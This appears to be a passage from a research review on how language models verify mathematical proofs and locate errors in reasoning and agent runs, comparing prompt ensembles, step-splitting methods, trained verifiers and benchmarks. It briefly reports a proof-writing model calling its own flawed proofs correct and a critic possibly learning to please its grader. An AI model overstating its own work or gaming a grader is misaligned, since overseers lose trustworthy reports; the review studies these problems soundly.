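Naik and colleagues searched for prompts that would help the small models catch more errors and reject less sound work. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write prompts, test them with gpt-oss-120B and revise them. The first search produced the 12 error-finding prompts described above. In 137 of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of these prompts led the model to the right error.

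That figure depends heavily on models' judgments. The proofs came with human grades but no record of where the errors were, so GPT-5 Mini annotated the errors using the correct proof and the marking scheme. The researchers inspected only 15 of the 140. gpt-oss-120B then decided whether its own critiques matched those annotations. The result therefore shows that two models largely agreed about the errors, which is weaker evidence than agreement with experts. The accuracy scores below are more reliable because they depend only on the human grades.

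No single prompt made the models reliable critics. The strictest, "Extreme Skeptic", found 108 of the 140 errors. Another used the models' tendency to fill in missing arguments by telling them to repair the proof, then reject it if it had needed substantive changes. But these prompts were too strict to use alone, rejecting up to 37.3% of sound proofs.

A second search for high balanced accuracy produced an ensemble of 12 calls. Five calls use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven each use a different prompt. For example, one checks the steps in order, another compares what the proof shows with what the problem asked for, and another checks that the conditions of each cited theorem hold. The system accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it, one more than a simple majority.

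Naik and colleagues report that the ensemble raised the small models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points and their self-consistency by up to 15.9 points, compared with the best of the three original prompts for each model. Qwen3.5-35B gained the most. On ProofBench, its self-consistency rose from 76.8% to 92.0%, and its balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, a gain of 9.7 points that slightly exceeds the headline figure of 9.1. Its balanced accuracy with the ensemble was higher than that of GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same proofs.

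However, the small models did not catch up in every respect. On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120B with the ensemble accepted 14% of flawed proofs, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low setting, while GPT-5.2 at its high setting accepted 5%. The 14% may be too low, because the benchmark includes the 200 proofs used in the search.

The ensemble succeeded where plain voting had failed because its calls check for different things. The researchers tested this with Qwen3.5-35B and gpt-oss-120B by running the best single prompt 12 times. Even when they picked the best voting threshold after seeing the results, repetition did not match the ensemble in accuracy or consistency. They also merged all the instructions into one long prompt, which did about as well as the original prompt. Repeated runs of one prompt are more likely to miss the same errors than runs of different prompts are. The threshold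 of eight also means that five calls reporting a problem are enough to override seven that report none.

Using different judges doesn't always help. When Mahdavi and colleagues averaged several judges' scores to choose the best of eight proofs, the results were generally no better than those of the best judge alone. Longer thinking can work as well as an ensemble. On a sample of 400 proofs, gpt-oss-120B's balanced accuracy was no higher with the ensemble at the normal thinking setting than with a single prompt at the high setting, although the ensemble did better for the other small models. Combining the ensemble with longer thinking brought further gains.

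All these scores are for whole-proof verdicts. They don't show whether the ensemble can say which step is wrong.

### Numbered steps and smaller checks

Several methods try to make errors easier to locate by reorganizing the solution or the check. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models write solutions in steps, each containing a single observation, calculation or deduction. If a solution's answer didn't match the known answer, the model had to name the first faulty step. The system then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there. As a control, the researchers joined the same steps into unbroken text and asked the model to quote the faulty passage.

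Depending on the model, the models cut the solution at or before the first error in 36% to 90% of cases when it was split into separate steps, and in 17% to 67% when it was unbroken text. Where a model cut matters because it was 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer when the part it kept was free of errors. The wording was the same in both conditions, so much of the benefit may come from having numbered steps to point to, which ProcessBench and Hard2Verify already provide. The figures are approximate because three Claude models, not people, decided where the first error was, and all three agreed only 68% of the time.

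The models were less successful when they had to decide for themselves whether a solution was wrong. They flagged 76% of wrong answers but also 25% of right ones. The loop corrected 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and changed 3.9% of those that were right to wrong ones.

Another method replaces one long critique with many small checks. *NCV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides each step into single claims. For each claim, the model gets the problem and the claims it has already accepted, and answers only "correct" or "incorrect". It checks each claim three times, and the majority answer counts. The first claim it rejects is taken as the first error. On ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-32B scored a balanced F1 of 61.4 with this method, compared with 49.3 for a vote among eight full critiques. The model wrote an average of 28 tokens per solution instead of 1,619, though it had to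 reread the earlier claims for every check. Letting it reason about each claim raised the score to 69.0.

The gains were much smaller for two larger models. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 61.2 to 63.3, and Llama-3.3-70B stayed at 58.0. The small checks mainly made Llama stricter. On the OlympiadBench problems, it located 49.0% of errors, up from 31.0%, but accepted only 54.3% of sound solutions, down from 94.1%.

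Some of this strictness comes from judging a solution step by step and accepting it only if every step passes. If a critic accepts each sound step 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept a sound ten-step solution only about 60% of the time. Mahdavi and colleagues saw this effect when they had models judge proofs this way. The proofs that passed were more often sound, but so many sound proofs failed that overall accuracy dropped.

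### Rewriting and expanding proofs

Barkallah and colleagues developed a method that splits a proof into larger, self-contained parts. It uses the same language model in three stages:

1. The model rewrites the proof as a series of blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. The instructions forbid it to repair the proof as it goes.
2. It checks each block separately, taking the conclusions of the other blocks it relies on as given.
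3. It reviews all the complaints, discards those that are trivial or result from the rewriting, and matches the rest to steps in the original proof.

In one Olympiad solution, an early result shows that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma cites this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set could contain 1 and −2. The model caught the mistake in the rewritten proof, where the earlier result appears next to the lemma.

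The researchers tested the method and the ordinary prompt on Hard2Verify with GPT-5.4 mini, running each eight times and counting a complaint from any run. The method caught about as many flawed steps as the ordinary prompt but made 28% fewer false flags per proof. Just letting the model read the rewritten proof while checking the original also beat the ordinary prompt. Without the final review, the method did worse than the ordinary prompt, so separate checks are useful only if something filters their complaints.

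Errors in research mathematics were much harder to find. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a total of 109 errors. Even with eight runs, both the new method and the ordinary prompt missed roughly 40% of them. The researchers also tested both methods on 16 proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems problems from their own research. Referees had found 24 errors in these proofs, and a critique got credit only for errors it explained correctly. In a single run with GPT-5.5, the new method found 66% of the errors and the ordinary prompt found 54%, a difference of only about three errors.

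Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, also used First Proof material but had the critic expand each step instead of looking directly for faults. The critic writes out the missing detail and lists what comes from the proof itself, what comes from outside sources and what is routine. It can call a step flawed only if it identifies a specific false statement or invalid inference, and it must then reconsider that objection. The system accepts a proof only when the critic has verified every step, and rejects it after five rounds without progress.

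Sun tested this on 11 valid and 10 invalid proofs, running each method three times. A method got credit for an invalid proof only if it rejected the proof and identified a faulty step. The numbers below are averages.

| Method | Valid proofs correct (of 11) | Invalid proofs correct (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
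| Codex with GPT-5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, expanding each step | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Expanding each step led to no false acceptances among the ten invalid proofs, but it did no better overall than reading the proof sentence by sentence, because it caught one more invalid proof and wrongly rejected one more valid one. Ten invalid proofs are too few to show that false acceptances are rare, since a method that accepts a quarter of such proofs would have about a 6% chance of catching all ten. The abstract of a later version, *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs*, calls expanding steps indispensable for locating subtle errors, a stronger claim than these results support.

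The three valid proofs that the method rejected relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. One proof relied on a certain group consisting of matrices, which experts in the field take for granted. The critic rejected it because such groups don't always consist of matrices. When Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's original conditions, the critic accepted the proof.

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun simply asked it to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that the model's training data may have included First Proof material, which is public, so this result doesn't show that the simple prompt is better. Finding out whether the more elaborate procedure is worth the extra computation would require new, unpublished proofs.

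## Does training a verifier beat prompting a stronger model?

Training a model to check reasoning usually makes it a better verifier, but it is harder for a small trained verifier to beat a stronger model that is only prompted. The best evidence that it can do so on difficult proofs comes from Kong and colleagues, who reported in July 2026 that their trained verifier had a balanced F1 of 82.1 on a set of advanced proofs, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5-xhigh.

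### A trained verifier for advanced proofs

Kong and colleagues started with Intern-S2-Preview-35B, the open model that came last on VerifierBench, and improved it in stages:

1. They used reinforcement learning with a reward for the right verdict.
2. They replaced that reward with one that also depends on the critic's reasons. gpt-oss-120b graded each critique during training, using the stricter VerifierBench score. For example, a critique of the proof about the circle earns 1 for finding both errors and 0.75 for finding only the fatal one.
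3. They added expert annotations of difficult proofs, for a total of about 2,000.
4. They added about 1,200 repaired proofs. Most of the difficult proofs were flawed, so a model trained on them could learn to reject too readily. The researchers had models revise flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, then kept the revisions that passed checks by strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5.
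5. They had the verifier check each proof eight times and accept it only if all eight checks did, a rule they took from *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025).

The table shows the results on 94 VerifierBench proofs that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Verifier | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
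| Reward for verdicts | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With more annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| With eight checks that must agree | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted | 65.0% | 75.8% | 69.9 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh, prompted | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |

The repaired proofs raised the score most, by 12.7 points. Every version before they were added scored below GPT-5.5-xhigh. Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts added 2.6 points. The extra annotations lowered the score until the repaired proofs balanced them.

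Requiring all eight checks to accept a proof lowered the share of sound proofs accepted surprisingly little, from 81.4% with a single check to 79.4%. If the checks were independent, all eight would accept only 19% of sound proofs, so the trained verifier must give nearly the same verdict on a sound proof every time. It was less consistent on flawed proofs, which is why repeated checks caught more of them.

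### How strong is the comparison with GPT-5.5?

The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 34 sound and 60 flawed proofs. On that basis, the final verifier would have accepted 27 sound proofs and rejected 51 flawed ones, while GPT-5.5-xhigh would have accepted 21 or 22 and rejected 48. The 11.5-point lead comes from eight or nine proofs. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the lead has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. The real margin is probably smaller because both systems judged the same proofs, but the size of the lead is still very uncertain.

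The trained verifier's lead over GPT-5.5-xhigh doesn't depend on the unanimity rule, which Kong and colleagues don't describe GPT-5.5-xhigh as using. The verifier scored 79.1 without the rule. Requiring more checks to agree can't make a critic accept more sound proofs, so even if the rule had let GPT-5.5-xhigh catch every flawed proof without rejecting any more sound ones, its balanced F1 would have been only 77.4.

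A more serious problem is that the trained verifier's lead may come more from learning the annotators' standards than from being better at finding errors. Before the unanimity rule was applied, it rejected slightly fewer flawed proofs than GPT-5.5-xhigh (77.0% against 80.0%), so its whole lead came from accepting more sound ones. On the full benchmark, nearly all of GPT-5.5-xhigh's false rejections were due to excessive strictness. The trained verifier had learned from labels made under the same protocol as the test labels, which gave it many chances to learn which omissions the annotators would tolerate. That is useful if the goal is to grade proofs by their standard, but a prompt that explained the standard more clearly, or included a few annotated examples, might give GPT-5.5-xhigh some of the same advantage.

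The verifier may also have trained on other attempts at the problems in the test. Its training proofs answer problems from ProverBench, the proof-writing half of the benchmark, and ProverBench shares problems with VerifierBench. The researchers held out individual proofs, and they claim only that the verifier generalizes to new proofs. The verifier also receives a reference solution when it grades ProverBench, and the researchers don't say whether either system had one in this test.

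These scores cover only verdicts. Training rewarded the verifier for finding the right error, but the comparison doesn't show how often it did, or whether it located errors better than GPT-5.5-xhigh.

### Rewarding the right reasons

Kong and colleagues' reward still gives a critic half credit when it rejects a flawed proof for bad reasons. Shao and colleagues' reward for DeepSeekMath-V2 is stricter. They multiply it by a second model's grade for the critique, so a critic that gives the proof the right score but invents the faults can earn nothing. To train the second model, experts graded critiques as 0, 0.5 or 1.

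The second model's grades for the critiques rose with this training, but they were also part of the reward, so some of the rise could come from the critic learning to write critiques that this particular model grades highly. Kong and colleagues provide more independent evidence. Rewarding reasons improved their verifier's verdicts, and the verdict scores don't depend on the model that judged the reasons. However, the verifier caught only about three more flawed proofs out of 60.

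Shao and colleagues also used the two models to label new proofs. The critic analyzes each proof several times, and the second model repeatedly checks any analysis that reports a fault. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score pass these checks, the proof gets that score. If the checks confirm no faults, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. The researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments but don't give an agreement rate.

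They had a practical reason to train a model for checking instead of relying on the proof writer. When one model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore gave the writer a reward for honest self-assessment:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

A writer that produces a worthless proof and correctly explains why it fails can still receive a reward of 0.24. If it claims that the proof is perfect, it receives nothing. Shao and colleagues don't compare their verifier's accuracy with that of prompted models, so their results show that a trained verifier can be useful, but not that it is better than a prompted one.

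### Training on 40,000 expert labels

Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained OPV, a 32-billion-parameter verifier, on over 40,000 expert annotations. The experts mostly annotated solutions on which the current version of the verifier gave inconsistent answers. Another model first rewrites the long reasoning as a short solution, leaving out abandoned attempts. OPV then identifies the first faulty step, if there is one.

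OPV's reward gives partial credit when the verifier names a step near the error. The reward is −1 if the verifier is wrong about whether the solution contains an error, and otherwise λᵈ, where *d* is the distance in steps between the verifier's answer and the right one, and λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, naming step 2 of the cosine chain would earn 1, naming step 3 would earn 0.5, and reporting no error would earn −1. Partial credit lets the verifier learn from near misses on hard problems, where it rarely finds the exact step.

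The table gives the percentage of solutions on which each model identified the exact first error or correctly found none. Every model had eight votes per solution and no reference answer. OPV-Bench is the researchers' own set of about 2,200 solutions.

| Model | OPV-Bench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the base model | 61.7% | 75.8% |
| OPV-32B | 71.9% | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, prompted | 56.9% | 83.2% |
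| Qwen3-Max-Preview, prompted | 61.0% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 57.9% | 84.7% |

Training raised the base model's score by 10 points on OPV-Bench and 5 on ProcessBench. The trained verifier easily beat larger prompted models on OPV-Bench but lost to them on ProcessBench. The paper's headline result, 83.1 for the verifier against 76.3 for Qwen3-Max-Preview, comes from OPV-Bench and only measures whether a model noticed that a solution was flawed. It is also an ordinary F1 score for recognizing sound solutions, so it isn't comparable with balanced F1.

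One reason for the reversal may be that the two benchmarks define errors differently. OPV's annotators did not count a flaw as an error if two or three sentences could fix it and it came before the first definite error. VerifierBench, which several of the same researchers later built, treats a proof with such a flaw as incorrect. A verifier trained under one rule could therefore notice the flaw and still lose credit under the other.

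OPV was still useful on data that people had not prepared for it. Wu and colleagues ran it on 674,000 model-written solutions that had passed a final-answer check, and it flagged 53,700 of them. Experts agreed with 44 of the 50 flags they reviewed. This suggests that at least 7% of the solutions were flawed, since OPV may have missed others.

### Learning to judge steps from final answers

Labels that only record whether a final answer is right are much cheaper than expert annotations. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) used 3,200 such labels to train small verifiers with a method called TIPS. Each verifier reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is right. Its reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels.

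The method can still teach step checking because finding a wrong step is a good way to predict a wrong answer. A model that notices the false identity in the cosine chain is more likely to predict that 28 is wrong, so training reinforces the reasoning that found the identity. Fan and colleagues express this as a lower limit on how much the model's reasoning must reveal about the steps, measured in bits:

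information about the steps ≥ *U* − *E* − *L*

Here *U* is the uncertainty about the answer before the model reasons, *E* is the uncertainty implied by its error rate, and *L* is the uncertainty that would remain if every step label were known. Suppose the answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, so *U* is 1 bit. If the model's predictions are wrong 10% of the time, *E* is about 0.47 bits. If *L* is 0.2 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps. This is a weak guarantee for a long solution, and it doesn't ensure that the model's step labels are accurate. The guarantee is even weaker when many right answers come from flawed reasoning, because the step labels are then less useful for predicting whether the answer is right.

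The gains on ProcessBench were large. The balanced F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, rose from 60.3 to 85.2, above GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude-4.7-Opus (79.3) but below o1-mini (87.9). A version of Qwen3-4B without long reasoning rose from 63.8 to 77.7.

Some of the 25-point gain may come from learning to finish with a usable answer, which Khalifa and colleagues found that small reasoning models often failed to do when prompted as critics. When Fan and colleagues used the same reasoning model to choose among eight solutions, training raised its accuracy only from 72.8% to 73.3%, so its score of 60.3 before training evidently understated its ability to judge solutions.

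Other tests support the view that the method teaches checking. After training to solve problems instead of checking solutions, the non-reasoning version scored 62.8 on ProcessBench, slightly lower than before. Training it to output labels without first reasoning added only 0.7 points. Two annotators reviewed the TIPS-trained version's feedback on 60 solutions and found that it located the first error in 47 but explained it correctly in only 38.

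The method can also fail. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at predicting final answers, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. The researchers think it had learned to recognize wrong answers without carefully checking the steps. Proofs have no final answer to compare, so this kind of label isn't available for them.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses final-answer labels to train a scalar PRM. The PRM estimates the probability, *pₜ*, that the chain contains an error by step *t*, and the method combines these estimates into one probability for the whole chain:

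P(error) = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

Steps with higher error probabilities get larger weights, and a smaller α increases the difference. If the four cosine steps had values of 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 0.95, a plain average would be 0.49, but the formula gives 0.67 with α = 1. The researchers found that using only the highest value, which seems simpler, taught the model to judge the complete chain and ignore the earlier steps.

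This PRM scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, the best result among the methods the researchers compared that didn't use human step labels. But a PRM that Zheng and colleagues built from the same 7-billion-parameter model with human labels scored 56.5. In another experiment, the researchers labelled each chain by whether people had marked any of its steps as wrong. The method then nearly matched a PRM trained on every step label. This suggests that right answers reached through flawed reasoning cause much of the shortfall, although that experiment also used a different base model and α.

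In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) also train their verifier by rewarding only its verdict on the whole solution, but it can run Python and checks both forward from the problem and backward from the answer. When choosing among 128 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, it picked one with the right answer for 79.0% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a prompted Qwen3-4B reasoning model. This result doesn't show whether the verifier can locate errors.

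### How well the gains carry over

The most informative comparison with recent models comes from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, who in October 2026 trained several copies of Qwen3-4B. They trained one copy on their Lean-based labels, one on the human labels in PRM800K, and one only on solving problems. They also prompted four commercial models.

In the table, the LeanPRM-Bench score is the percentage of proofs in which a model labelled every step correctly. The Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench columns give balanced accuracy for verdicts on whole solutions, and the ProcessBench column gives balanced F1 for finding the first error.

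| Verifier | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 74.3 |
| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 52.4 | 71.2 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 83.0 |
| Trained on Lean-based labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 74.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 71.7 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 80.3 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 84.5 |
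| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 78.3 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 75.3 | 85.5 | 83.2 | 79.8 |

The best training data depended on the test. PRM800K consists of solutions to competition problems with short answers, and training on it added 8.7 points on ProcessBench, which contains similar problems. Training on the Lean-based labels, which come from proofs, added only 0.6 points there but worked much better than training on PRM800K for the two external collections of Olympiad solutions, Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench.

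For short-answer problems, training can bring a very small model close to the best prompted models. The PRM800K verifier beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ProcessBench and came within 2 points of the three Claude models. Fan and colleagues report a similar score of 85.2, though they used a different prompt. Developers checking this kind of work can therefore get good results by training a cheap model on existing labels.

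The small verifiers were still clearly behind the commercial models on difficult proofs. The one trained on Lean-based labels scored 72.8 on Hard2Verify, while the commercial models scored between 81.0 and 86.0. A version with about three times as much training reached 79.0, but it scored 72.6 on ProcessBench, lower than the untrained model. The small verifiers matched some commercial models on LeanPRM-Bench, but this is weaker evidence because the benchmark's labels came from the same process as the training labels. Some of the benchmark's labels are probably wrong, and a model trained on similar mistakes may be more likely to agree with them.

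The gains carried over to solutions by other models. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the proofs for the Lean-based training set, and neither wrote any of the Hard2Verify solutions. However, the 36-point improvement on Hard2Verify overstates how much the verifier learned about mathematics. The untrained model's balanced accuracy was 37.1, lower than the 50 it would get by accepting everything, probably because answers in the wrong format counted as mistakes. The verifier trained on Lean-based labels beat the one trained on PRM800K, which had also learned the format, by 9.7 points.

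These comparisons mix the effects of training and size, since the commercial models are presumably far larger than 4 billion parameters. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that training on their data improved Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the three proof benchmarks in the table. A frontier model trained in the same way might therefore beat both the small verifiers and the same frontier model with prompting alone, but they didn't test this.

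There is less evidence outside mathematics. Fan and colleagues also applied TIPS to agents that search for information and use software tools, where it improved the accuracy of finding the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. They attribute the smaller gains to the fact that individual steps are less closely tied to the outcome, since an agent can fail by leaving out an action without taking any clearly wrong step. They trained these verifiers on agent tasks, so the results don't show whether a verifier trained on mathematics would be better at checking other work.

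## How well do models locate errors outside mathematics?

Outside mathematics, a step may be an action or an observation instead of a deduction, so a checker may need facts that the written reasoning doesn't contain. Much of the recent work concerns AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as search engines and booking systems. Later reasoning can't always undo an agent's mistake, because the agent may already have deleted a file or sent an email to the wrong person.

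### Judging an agent's actions

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had five models attempt 200 tasks each and collected the resulting 1,000 runs. The tasks come from four older benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages), GAIA (open-ended web research), BFCL (long sequences of tool calls) and τ²-Bench (customer service conversations governed by a policy). A checker reads a run and gives each of the agent's 8,509 steps one of three labels:

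- +1 if the step is correct and moves the task forward, which includes correcting an earlier mistake.
- 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be dead.
- −1 if it is wrong or harmful, such as misreading a tool's output or breaking the policy. Later steps that depend on the mistake also get −1, until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated.

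In one run, the agent's error was accepting a user's claim without looking it up. Such a step may contain no false statement, like a gap in a proof.

The table gives seven of the 20 models tested. Both columns are ordinary accuracies, so they aren't comparable with balanced F1.

| Model | Steps labelled correctly | First error correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
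| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 72.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

The step scores overstate how well the models find errors, because most steps are labeled +1. Based on the published share of each label, a checker that gave every step +1 would be right about 63% of the time, better than Llama-3.3-70B did. On BFCL, where errors are rarest, the same checker would be right about 77% of the time, while GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 64.9%.

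Finding the first error was harder for every model in the table. Gemini's gap of 16 points is about the same as GPT-5's on Hard2Verify, although the two benchmarks use different measures. The kind of task also mattered, especially for small models. Qwen3-4B's first-error accuracy fell from 59.2% on HotpotQA to 29.2% on GAIA, while Gemini's fell only from 70.4% to 65.2%.

Better models may have little room to score higher against the step labels. Pairs of annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps, but they could see labels suggested by three language models. Other people who relabelled 100 runs without the suggestions matched the original labels on 84% of steps, only slightly more than Gemini did. Fan, Chen and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mainly made the work easier. The suggestions may also have biased the annotators, but the annotators clearly didn't just copy them, since each of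 the three models agreed with the final labels on only 67% to 72% of steps.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether models could identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Their dataset, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the decisive step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. The reasoning models tested, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are now well out of date.

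The decisive step isn't always the first error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest point after which every feasible continuation fails:

t* = the smallest t such that no continuation from step t succeeds

Suppose an agent books a flight for the wrong day, and the airline allows changes until the agent's fifth step. The booking is the first error, but failure becomes inevitable only when the deadline passes. A definition based on when failure becomes inevitable is precise but hard to apply, because nobody can try every way the agent could have continued. Annotators have to judge whether the agent could still have recovered, and they may disagree.

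Agent Error Bench asks for the earliest error in failed runs from three sources: ALFWorld, WebShop and GAIA. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues report these averages across the three:

| Method | Correct step | Correct step and module |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, binary search | 18.7% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted directly | 28.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 with AgentDebug | 45.0% | 31.3% |
| GPRM-14B | 54.0% | 39.0% |

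To be scored correct in the last column, a method must also identify the part of the agent at fault. AgentDebug, a procedure made for this kind of diagnosis, raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 17 points without changing the model. GPRM-14B did even better, although its developers trained it to check mathematics and didn't adapt it to agents. This is some evidence that training on mathematics can help a verifier check other work. But GPT-4.1 is an old model without long reasoning, so the result doesn't show that trained verifiers beat current prompted models at diagnosing agents.

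Failed runs often contain several errors, and a benchmark that accepts only one answer misses most of them. *TRAIL* (2025) therefore requires checkers to find all of them. It contains 148 records with 841 errors, nearly six per record, in more than 20 categories, according to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026). Some records come from a team of research agents and others from a single agent that writes and runs code. The coding records are much longer, so they also test whether a checker can keep track of a long history. The benchmark scores checkers on finding the errors, categorizing them, and doing both at once.

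### Errors that a chain later repairs

Reasoning models often abandon an approach or correct themselves partway through a chain of thought. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench to test critics on such chains. It contains 1,236 chains, averaging about 4,400 tokens, by three early reasoning models on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Because labelling every paragraph would have taken too long, GPT-4 grouped the paragraphs into sections, about 16 per chain. Annotators then recorded whether each section contained an error, whether it was useful, and whether any reflection in it was correct.

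A benchmark of this kind needs a rule for whether an error still counts after the chain corrects it. In DeltaBench, annotators judge each section individually, so a flawed section should keep its error label even if a later section corrects it. An extension proposed in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* ignores corrected errors. It removes everything the chain has withdrawn, then checks whether each remaining statement is true and follows from the statements it depends on. If the cosine chain went on to correct itself, steps 2 and 3 would be removed and the chain would count as sound.

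A critic that reported step 2 would therefore be right under one rule and wrong under the other. Judging only the mistakes that remain makes sense for deciding whether to trust the conclusion, while labelling every mistake is more useful for studying how a model reasons. For agents, the choice also depends on what the mistake did, since an agent can correct a false belief but can't take back an email that someone has already read.

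DeltaBench scores critics by their ordinary F1 on flawed sections, averaged over chains.

| Verifier | Flawed sections found | Flags that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 57.2% | 37.4% | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5% | 32.5% | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 30.3% | 35.0% | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 32.7% | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 28.2% | 29.4% | 26.4 |
| o1-mini | 22.9% | 22.9% | 19.9 |

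This ranking is very different from the one on ProcessBench, where o1-mini was far ahead of GPT-4o and both PRMs. One possible reason is that DeltaBench requires critics to find every flawed section. A critic that stops after one error can do well on ProcessBench but will miss most of the errors in DeltaBench. He and colleagues also used automatic checks to select chains that were likely to contain errors, which favors critics that flag many sections.

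The PRMs may be better than their results suggest. The researchers counted a section as flagged if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average for the whole dataset. If the scores follow a bell curve, this rule flags about 16% of sections, however many are actually wrong. In 49% of chains, the section that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored lowest was flawed.

Prompted critics got worse as chains grew from 1,000–3,000 tokens to 4,000–7,000. The PRMs, which score sections in order, were steadier but had lower scores overall. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well the models of late 2026 handle long chains.

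### Spatial reasoning

More recently, *DATUM* (Wang, 2026) used questions about maps, starting with 283 chains of reasoning by GPT-4o that had reached the right conclusion. A script changed one value in each chain but left the conclusion alone. One language-model judge then read each chain as a whole, and another labelled it sentence by sentence. Both had to name the altered sentence as the first wrong one.

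| Planted error | Chains | Found, whole chain | Found, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time × 1.5 | 42 | 1 | 41 |
| Latitude + 0.3° | 75 | 21 | 68 |
| Wrong arithmetic result | 26 | 4 | 22 |
| Distance × 1.5 | 63 | 13 | 50 |
| Clock time + 1 hour | 14 | 2 | 10 |
| Compass direction reversed | 63 | 9 | 38 |
| Total | 283 | 50 (18%) | 229 (81%) |

Judging each sentence made a very large difference here, while labelling each step of Hard2Verify solutions helped only about half of the models. This is probably because many of the planted values contradict data supplied with the question, so a judge will find them if it compares each sentence with the data. A judge that mainly considers whether the conclusion is right is less likely to make that comparison. However, neither judge reliably separated errors in the reasoning from errors in the conclusion. All the conclusions were right, but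 both judges rejected about a quarter of them.

DATUM works somewhat like Lean. A language model translates the question and the reasoning into formal statements, and a program with fixed rules recalculates distances, directions and times from the map data. It found 254 of the planted errors (90%) and rejected none of the conclusions. The comparison slightly favors DATUM because it only had to mark the altered statement as wrong, whereas a judge that flagged a genuine earlier mistake got no credit.

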